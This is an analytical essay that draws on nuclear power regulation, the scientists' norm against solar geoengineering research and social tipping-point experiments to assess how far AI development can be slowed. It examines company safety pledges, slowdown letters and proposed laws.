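Researchers usually compare overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if its builders finished it overnight and paid no interest. In 2010 dollars, American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity or less. Those begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Construction had taken 40 to 60 months for plants completed in the 1960s and routinely took 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s, as Pielke (2026) reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

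Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus made the broadest comparison in a 2016 study, which the Breakthrough Institute summarises in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. They collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of those built worldwide. Costs rose much more slowly in most of the other countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

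Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which makes slow projects expensive. They calculated that the French figures omitted €33 billion of a true total of €106 billion. They also doubted that small reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s are relevant to modern ones, and pointed out that the South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics had confused changes in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final bills.

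The critics are right about interest. If a builder spreads its spending evenly and borrows at 10 per cent, interest adds 28 per cent to the cost of a five-year project and 87 per cent to that of a 12-year one. But both sides agree that costs rose in most countries after 1970 and rose fastest in the United States.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

Safety rules multiplied in the 1970s. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and regulators often applied new requirements to half-built plants. Workers then had to tear out and redo finished work, which delayed other crews.

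Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 categories. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the cost increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Both new rules and poor planning contributed to this, the rules because engineers had to redo designs and document the changes.

Workers also became less productive over the same years, installing 40 per cent less steel and 50 per cent less concrete per hour. In a 1980 study that the Institute for Progress cites, each worker lost 11 hours a week to waiting for materials and tools, eight to overcrowding and poor coordination between crews, and almost six to redoing work. Better management could have prevented much of the waiting, whatever the safety rules were.

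Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate these causes for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside a plant after an accident. They attributed about 30 per cent of the building's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work, another 30 per cent or so to redesign for safety and other reasons, and the remaining 40 per cent to other declines in workers' performance. The building accounted for only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, so the Institute for Progress goes too far in treating the 30 per cent for interruptions as regulation's minimum share of the cost increase for whole plants.

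Utilities also kept ordering different designs, so builders had less chance to apply what they had learned. Weak demand for electricity explains cancellations better than costs. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the industry's decline.

### Whether regulation raised costs tenfold

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* claims that safety oversight raised the construction costs of American nuclear plants tenfold. Costs rose by about that much between the cheapest plants of the 1960s and the most expensive later ones, but regulation's share of the increase is harder to establish.

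The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that regulation drove up the cost of nuclear power and identifies two sudden increases. Costs rose by about 25 per cent after the Calvert Cliffs court decision of 1971, which required much fuller environmental reviews. Reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones. If regulation caused all of both increases, it multiplied costs by 3.5 (1.25 × 2.8). An older estimate is that regulation raised costs by 176 per cent between the late 1960s and mid-1970s. Using that figure instead of the 25 per cent gives a multiple of nearly eight (2.76 × 2.8).

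Even an eightfold estimate of regulation's effect is probably too high, because it doesn't account for poor management and every other cause of the increase in costs after 1979. Regulation probably made American reactors several times more expensive, but the evidence does not support a factor of ten.

### France and South Korea

| Country | Overnight cost per kilowatt (2010 dollars) | Construction time |
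|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s, up to nearly $11,000 after 1979 | 40 to 60 months, later 150 to 200 |
| France | Modest rises within its main series, larger ones with new designs | 65 to 90 months for the main series |
| Japan | $1,300 to $2,400 in the 1970s, $2,200 to $5,700 later | About 48 months on average |
| South Korea | $3,500 in 1972, $1,690 in 1997, up to $2,061 by 2013 | 50 to 58 months, later 72 to 79 |

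France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public or parliamentary debate. One state-owned utility, EDF, built the same design repeatedly. EDF's head said that when an engineer had a good idea, the company kept it for the next series, "but right now, we change nothing". Costs still rose with each new series because the designs became more complex.

South Korea began with imported reactors and settled on a standard design in 1984. A single company designs, builds and runs its plants, so it can apply what it learns on one project to the next. A scandal over parts certificates in 2012 delayed several reactors and is a reason for some caution about the company's unaudited costs. But even if the true costs were 50 per cent higher than reported, South Korea would have built its latest reactors for less than a third of the cost of the most expensive American ones.

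Both countries had safety regulators, so it is possible to build reactors much more cheaply without abolishing regulation. Their governments could also commit to a long series of plants, which is difficult in the United States, where dozens of utilities place their own orders and opponents can sue. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. This fits the view that local opposition raises costs, though those states may also differ in other ways that affect costs.

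### Accidents and blame

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. People living within 50 miles received on average about a sixth of the radiation of a chest X-ray, and long-term studies found no detectable effect on public health. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the safety regulator since 1975, paused licensing and issued hundreds of new requirements, which changed the cost of dozens of other plants. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*.

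The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine was far worse, and its political effects spread further. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that growth in the number of plants then fell sharply and permanently, mainly in democracies. They also found that fossil fuel companies gave more to American politicians after the accident, and that members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power.

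These results suggest that competitors used public fear, though donors may also have chosen politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. The Chernobyl accident also can't explain why American costs rose so much before 1986. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as only one of the industry's problems.

Regulators have personal reasons to be cautious. They will be blamed if a reactor they approved melts down, but people who die from coal smoke while a reactor is delayed for five years cannot know that an earlier approval might have saved them. The NRC once proposed exempting materials with very low radioactivity from its controls so that its staff could focus on larger risks. Members of the public called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the NRC abandoned the plan.

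### Italy and Germany

Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power by political decision. In an Italian referendum in 1987, the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 per cent of the vote on each of three questions, and the country closed all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 planned to build new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, a few months after the Fukushima disaster.

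In Germany, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided to phase out nuclear power gradually. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, then ordered a faster phase-out after Fukushima. The last reactors closed in April 2023. According to a study cited in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), closing the first half of the country's reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and air pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year. The benefits, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, came to $0.2 billion.

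A government can reverse a phase-out with a single vote while the plants are still running. Once the owners have started dismantling them and the staff have left, a new government has to start almost from the beginning.

### The harm done by burning coal instead

Critics of this long restraint argue that it caused far more deaths than it prevented. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, natural gas about 3 and nuclear power 0.03, according to estimates that AI Impacts uses. A fifth of American electricity is about 800 terawatt-hours a year, so generating that much from nuclear power instead of coal would save about 20,000 lives a year.

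That figure looks too high for the United States in recent years. The *UCLA Law Review* article attributes 13,200 deaths to coal power in 2010, when coal supplied about 45 per cent of the country's electricity. That is roughly seven deaths per terawatt-hour, or just under 6,000 deaths a year for the same switch. The toll was higher when coal plants were dirtier, but even 6,000 deaths a year is enormous.

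Makarin and colleagues estimate that the decline in nuclear building after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. They warn readers not to take the number literally. They could not put a value on any meltdowns avoided by building fewer reactors, but they also found that countries kept older reactors running for longer, and older reactors have more accidents.

The argument is strongest for the 1970s and 1980s, when utilities commonly built coal plants instead of nuclear ones and some leading environmentalists preferred coal. It is weaker today. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* calculates that, at current American construction costs, a new reactor would need a carbon tax of over $200 a tonne to compete with the most efficient gas plants.

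### How long a reversal takes

American policy has turned in favour of nuclear power, partly because AI companies want the electricity. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up licensing. The NRC finalised its first major change to reactor rules under the order 17 months later, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The new rule lets companies support their applications with test results from government demonstration reactors.

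A second rule, which also carried out a law Congress passed in 2024, followed on 30 October 2026. Hearings on disputed applications often took years, and the NRC now aims to finish most of them in about a year by holding them during its technical review (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule*, 2026). The NRC had published a much larger proposal, 553 pages long, in July (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

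The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that weakening regulation for the sake of AI could expose the public to more radiation. The hearing rule doesn't change the safety standards, so the warning applies better to a third change, which limits an independent safety committee mainly to new designs and important safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role*, 2026). Faster hearings may save less money than supporters hope, because much of the cost comes from the concrete, steel and backup systems that the standards require.

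An earlier reform, meant to spare builders new demands halfway through a project, went wrong. In the 1990s the NRC began approving a complete design before construction, but builders at Vogtle then needed several layers of approval for each deviation from the plan. The two reactors cost about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt including interest.

A new reactor would take much longer to start than xAI's gas turbines, which were running within months. If a company applied for a licence at the start of 2027, got it in 18 months and built as fast as South Korea did recently, in about six years, the reactor would start in mid-2034, nine years after Trump's order. If construction took ten years, as it did for the first new reactor at Vogtle, the reactor would start in 2038.

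Restarting a closed reactor is faster than building a new one. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Its owner, Constellation, later set a target of restarting it in 2027. Google made a similar deal in October 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which closed in 2020 and is due to restart in early 2029. But the Three Mile Island reactor produces only about 0.8 gigawatts, less than the largest new data centres each need, and few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. When a technology company instead buys power from a plant that is already running, it mostly takes power that other customers would have used.

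### How far the comparison with AI goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, many of them about weapons. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it helps identify policies that would not work for AI.

A reactor is easy to regulate because nobody can build one in secret, it earns nothing for years, and its owner needs permission to switch it on. An AI company, by contrast, can start selling a model soon after training it and use the income to lobby or to train the next one. Anyone can copy a model once its parameters are public.

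Much of the value of nuclear power was cleaner air, which utilities could not charge for, so few companies had much to gain by fighting for nuclear power. AI developers expect to keep a large part of the value they create, so they will resist restrictions harder.

AI Impacts argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that strict rules in one leading country can slow a technology everywhere, because centres of innovation seldom move abroad intact. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, is based on one that ran in Tennessee in the 1960s. But China has increased its nuclear generation almost ninefold in two decades while American output stayed flat. Chinese AI developers are only months behind the Americans, so they would need much less time to take the lead if the United States stopped.

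Data centres and chip factories are the parts of AI that most resemble nuclear power. If legislators repeatedly changed the requirements for them during construction, costs would probably rise as they did for reactors, without much gain in safety. Governments that want safer AI rather than less of it should therefore settle the requirements before construction or training starts, and apply later changes only to new projects unless the danger is serious.

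Like the NRC, an agency with the power to approve AI models, such as the one the MONITOR Act would create, would be blamed for every approval that went wrong but hardly ever for delaying a useful model by two years. The excessive caution this encourages may be worth accepting for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because one failure could do more harm than any reactor accident. For ordinary models, Congress could set deadlines for decisions and require the agency to publish the expected cost of each delay.

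## Researchers' norms and companies' promises

Regulators slowed nuclear power with hundreds of detailed requirements, whereas scientists held back solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight, with almost no law. Most of them disapproved of the idea, so few people studied it and hardly anyone funded it. Many AI researchers and executives now say they want restraint too, and some companies have promised it, but these statements and promises have had much less effect so far.

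### What geoengineering could be worth

In the most widely discussed method, aircraft would release sulphur high in the atmosphere, where it would form particles that reflect sunlight. Volcanic eruptions can have the same effect. According to the chemist Paul Crutzen's *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006), Mount Pinatubo put about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere when it erupted in 1991, and this cooled the earth's surface by about 0.5°C over the following year.

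Crutzen used the eruption to estimate how much sulphur people would need. Six months afterwards, 6 million tonnes remained in the stratosphere, with a cooling effect of 4.5 watts per square metre, or 0.75 watts for each million tonnes. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts, so offsetting it would take:

4 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 5.3 million tonnes of sulphur

The particles fall out of the air within one to two years, so someone would have to replace 2.7 to 5.3 million tonnes a year. At Crutzen's price of $25 billion per million tonnes, that would cost roughly $65 billion to $130 billion a year. Later estimates are much lower, though they may assume less cooling. AI Impacts gives $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and the highest figure in Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) is $2.5 billion.

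AI Impacts puts the benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but they would be spread across the world. A single large country's net gain would be only about $10 billion a year. The global estimate also assumes that the method works well. Sulphur would not stop the oceans becoming more acidic, it might shift rainfall, and temperatures would jump if people suddenly stopped releasing it. The incentive that countries have resisted is therefore smaller than the global total.

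### How disapproval held back research

Before 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering. Many feared that a cheap technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Climate scientists also write the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, and government funders seem to follow those reports when they choose projects. So a researcher who took up geoengineering risked getting no grants and no respect. Govindasamy Bala, who co-wrote one of the first modelling studies in 2000, recalls in SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026) that even talking about it was taboo.

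The lack of research then became a reason for more delay. Large countries were unwilling to deploy the technology without outdoor tests, and opponents resisted the tests partly because nobody had shown that they were safe.

Crutzen was well placed to break the taboo, having shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on the ozone layer. In a 2006 essay, he argued that research on the subject "should not be tabooed". He wanted scientists to start with computer models and move on to small outdoor tests if the results were good, but he still much preferred cutting emissions. The journal printed six critical commentaries alongside the essay. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year on the subject.

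Crutzen probably gets too much of the credit. The political scientist Ina Möller notes in *Different Takes* that American and British research bodies and the US Defense Department were already organising workshops and reports in 2003 and 2004. Crutzen, writing with Mark Lawrence in 2017, said only that his essay and its commentaries "contributed to" breaking the taboo, according to an abstract published by RIFS, a research institute in Potsdam. But a scientist with a Nobel Prize could make the subject respectable in a way that a workshop could not, and a norm that works through reputation does little to restrain someone whose reputation is already secure.

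### Cancelled experiments and new money

Outdoor tests have been much slower to gain acceptance than papers. Harvard researchers began planning one, called SCoPEx, in 2015. They wanted to release chalk particles from a balloon and measure how the particles spread and reflected light. In 2021 they planned to test the equipment over Kiruna, Sweden. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, wrote that there were "no acceptable reasons" for the project, The Harvard Crimson reports. The project's advisory committee recommended suspending the flights, and the Keutsch Group, the Harvard team in charge, agreed. *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment* (Harvey, 2024) reports that the university ended the project in March 2024 without any field tests.

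The same year, researchers from the University of Washington sprayed salt water from an old aircraft carrier at Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. The city council learned of the project from the *New York Times* and voted unanimously to stop it. Researchers have used computer models instead of outdoor tests, and one international modelling project alone has produced 170 papers.

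Scientists' objections have less influence on people who don't need their approval. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide since 2022 despite researchers' objections. By 2025 it had released about 0.1 tons of the gas, roughly one 20-millionth of the amount needed to supply the million tonnes of sulphur in Crutzen's calculation. Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, is a more serious challenge. It has raised $75 million, or 28 per cent of all known funding for the field through 2025, according to SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026).

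| Funding for solar geoengineering | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2011 to 2015 | $19 million |
| 2021 to 2025 | $214 million |
| Already committed from 2026 onwards | $154 million |

Public funders have changed their minds too. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes the British agency's £56.8 million programme on climate cooling, which will pay for a few small outdoor experiments. Hundreds of researchers had earlier signed a call to end public funding, but in October 2026 more than 250 people attended a geoengineering summit in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

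Tennessee and Florida have banned deployment. Some supporters of such laws believe that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals, so the bans reflect more than the scientists' norm.

The norm took little effort to maintain, but within about three years it no longer restrained publishing. It has restrained outdoor tests for much longer, because a local council or an Indigenous organisation can stop a visible experiment but not a computer model. Large-scale deployment would require still more consent. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, estimate that ten states could cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century, but that only the United States and China could do so against strong opposition.

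### How common restraint is

Geoengineering is one of many technologies that people could have pursued but didn't. Matthijs Maas lists others in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States never built the 10-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

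Maas argues that people underestimate how often technologies are rejected. The weapons that states built are much better known than the ones they rejected, and people who do come across a rejected technology tend to assume that it would never have worked.

His list can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the dangerous technologies that people went ahead and built. Cost, bureaucratic rivalry and political instability ended many projects, and Maas finds public pressure or real concern about risk behind only a few. Geoengineering is therefore unusual, since its critics held it back mainly because they thought it was wrong or dangerous.

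Maas also names three conditions that helped in the past and were weak or missing for AI in 2022: a long wait before any profit, a single institution in control, and public aversion. The first two are still missing, but public aversion to AI has grown a great deal since then.

### How large a minority needs to be

A norm can change when enough people refuse to follow it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many it takes. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, but every group soon settled on one name.

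The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to use a different name every time.

| Committed minority | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 25% (five groups) | On average, 6% of the others used the new name at the end |
| 25% to 31% (five groups) | Most of the others adopted it in every group |

The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, one extra person made the difference between failure and success.

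A simplified version of their model shows why the change is so sudden. Suppose people copy whatever most of their last 12 partners did. If 15 per cent of the group always uses the new name, a person has a 0.07 per cent chance of meeting it at least seven times in 12. That chance rises to 0.5 per cent if the minority is 21 per cent of the group, and to 1.4 per cent if it is 25 per cent. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, so a small increase in the minority can start a chain of further switches.

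Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. Their subjects had no attachment to the old name and were paid to agree with each other. Other studies put the critical share anywhere from 3.5 to 40 per cent, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that in groups of language models playing a similar game, it took a larger minority to overturn a stronger convention.

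People naming a face lost a small payment if they used the new name too early, but an AI company that stops training before its rivals could lose its business. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* makes the general point that people who move first often lose out, even when everyone has reasons to change. A committed quarter of AI researchers might well change what their colleagues consider acceptable to say or work on, but they would be much less likely to make a company slow down.

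### What AI companies promised

AI companies began publishing formal safety promises in 2023.

| Date | Who | Promise | Weakness or later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven US companies, at the White House | Test models inside and outside the company before release | No penalty for a breach |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause training if safety measures fell behind a model's abilities | Dropped as a unilateral promise in February 2026 |
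| December 2023 | OpenAI | Hold back models that remained too risky after safeguards | Since April 2025, safeguards may change if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies, at a summit in Seoul | Not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceeded set limits | Each company sets its own limits |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the clearest of these pledges. It set thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards that each one required. In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger protection against misuse for biological weapons, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold.

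But the promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, when following it might have become expensive. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued. The company kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it led the field and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk.

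Anthropic's board could approve the change, and no outsider had the right to block it. Staff could argue or resign, and critics could complain. California's SB 53 now gives outsiders a little more power because it requires large developers to follow their published safety plans and justify weakening them.

### The White House Accord

The newest promises have deadlines. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due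 by 31 January 2027.

The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor also has a reason to be lenient if its client pays its fees and can replace it. The accord would be more useful if the government approved the auditors and required them to publish their main findings.

The accord is voluntary, but a company that ignored it would risk angering the president. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 showed that an informal request can work. That pressure could disappear with a change of president or policy. Any of the main federal bills before Congress would give outside testing a firmer basis.

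### What researchers, executives and voters want

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published a letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed it, founded xAI the same year.

The institute's October 2025 statement went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Over 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

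The letter *Pacing the Frontier* of 28 July 2026 came from people with more direct influence. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The companies employ far more than 4,400 people, so the signatories made up well under a quarter of the workforce. They also did not promise to stop work themselves, so they were not a committed minority in the sense that Centola and colleagues tested.

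Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

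David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit. The charge partly fits the testing requirements, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It fits the waiting period less well, because waiting would most disadvantage the company with the strongest model. But unless Chinese developers waited too, two waits would use up four to six months of America's lead over China, which is only six to nine months.

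The public is more cautious than the government. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent of Americans held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) found this in all five surveys it compared. In one of them, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America than in Europe and North America.

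### The difference between a view, a promise and a norm

People can sincerely want AI to slow down and still work every day to speed it up. The clearest sign that a group practises restraint, and doesn't only want it, is how it treats members who don't show any.

| Kind of restraint | Example | Consequence of acting against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated view | The 2023 pause letter | Usually none |
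| Promise | Anthropic's pledge to pause | Criticism, and perhaps some resignations |
| Enforced norm | Scientists' avoidance of geoengineering before 2006 | Lost grants and reputation |

Scientists could enforce their norm against geoengineering because they depended on one another for money and respect. AI companies pay for their own research and can publish it on their own websites, so professors who disapprove have little power over them. Stardust's investors have begun to free some geoengineering researchers from their dependence on other scientists.

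AI Impacts gives further reasons for doubt in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* Geoengineering was still a tiny field when scientists avoided it, whereas many people have built careers in AI. A breach is also harder to detect in AI, because a data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one updating a search engine. A norm that most companies obey may not be enough if one powerful system could cause a global disaster.

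### Katja Grace's case for restraint

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people worried about AI had dismissed restraint too quickly. Societies often slow valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons, and Grace cites vaccine trials, human cloning and genetic engineering as examples. Societies don't always need a treaty to do this. People may avoid something because it would harm them, because their neighbours would disapprove or because several countries independently pass similar laws.

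Grace's most useful argument is about the AI race. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building weapons, whatever the other side does. Grace changes the game by supposing that building AI also has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything. In this version, a side that builds loses one unit, a side that builds alone takes ten units from its rival if the world survives, and everyone loses ten units in a disaster.

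| Your average result | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

The best choice is now to copy the rival. With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and holding back is always better if it is above 90 per cent. Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. Extinction is surely far worse than losing a contest, so even a risk well below 45 per cent may not favour building. At a 10 per cent risk, building alone stops being worthwhile once extinction counts as more than eight times as bad as losing.

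However, if the rival will build anyway, making extinction worse in the model doesn't change the other side's best choice, because the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge was similar. Grace replies that a careful developer could still do more good by working on safety than by racing, since its rivals can use some of the results. In one of her models, the careful side should put all its effort into safety even though its rival puts in none.

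Grace also answers several critics. Scott Alexander, a blogger, worried that restraint would slow the most careful companies and let reckless ones win. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected regulation to fail and to turn AI researchers against the people asking for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about extinction from AI, thought that if the most careful companies stopped, another would build the dangerous system perhaps a year later. Grace thinks even a short delay is valuable because safety research continues and politics can change in the meantime.

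Byrnes's objection looks weaker in 2026, now that over a thousand AI company employees have asked for a slower pace and most of the public agrees. Alexander's objection remains the most serious. Grace guessed that persuading the ten most important company leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown. Four of the best-known leaders have since supported a slowdown, but Amodei still wants a law to bind everyone. This suggests that persuading leaders is only part of the problem.

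### Turning a view into a norm

Companies could start by making their promises conditional on each other. A company might refuse to pause alone but agree to do so if three named rivals also paused and outsiders could verify it. This would remove most of the disadvantage of going first, and only a few companies would have to agree. They would need legal advice, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and they would soon need a way to include Chinese developers.

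The promise should also cover an act that outsiders can recognise. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague for anyone to notice a breach. A rule against letting AI run a company's research without outside review would be easier to check, especially if auditors could see how the company used its chips.

Someone other than the company then has to penalize it for breaking the promise. Staff could refuse to work on the project, cloud companies could make keeping the promise a condition of their contracts, and large customers could buy elsewhere. Staff are the quickest to act, but their influence may shrink within a few years as AI takes over their work. A law would last longer, and legislators would find it easier to pass one that required companies to keep promises they had already made. Legislators should pass it before the promises become burdensome, because that is when companies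 are most likely to withdraw them.
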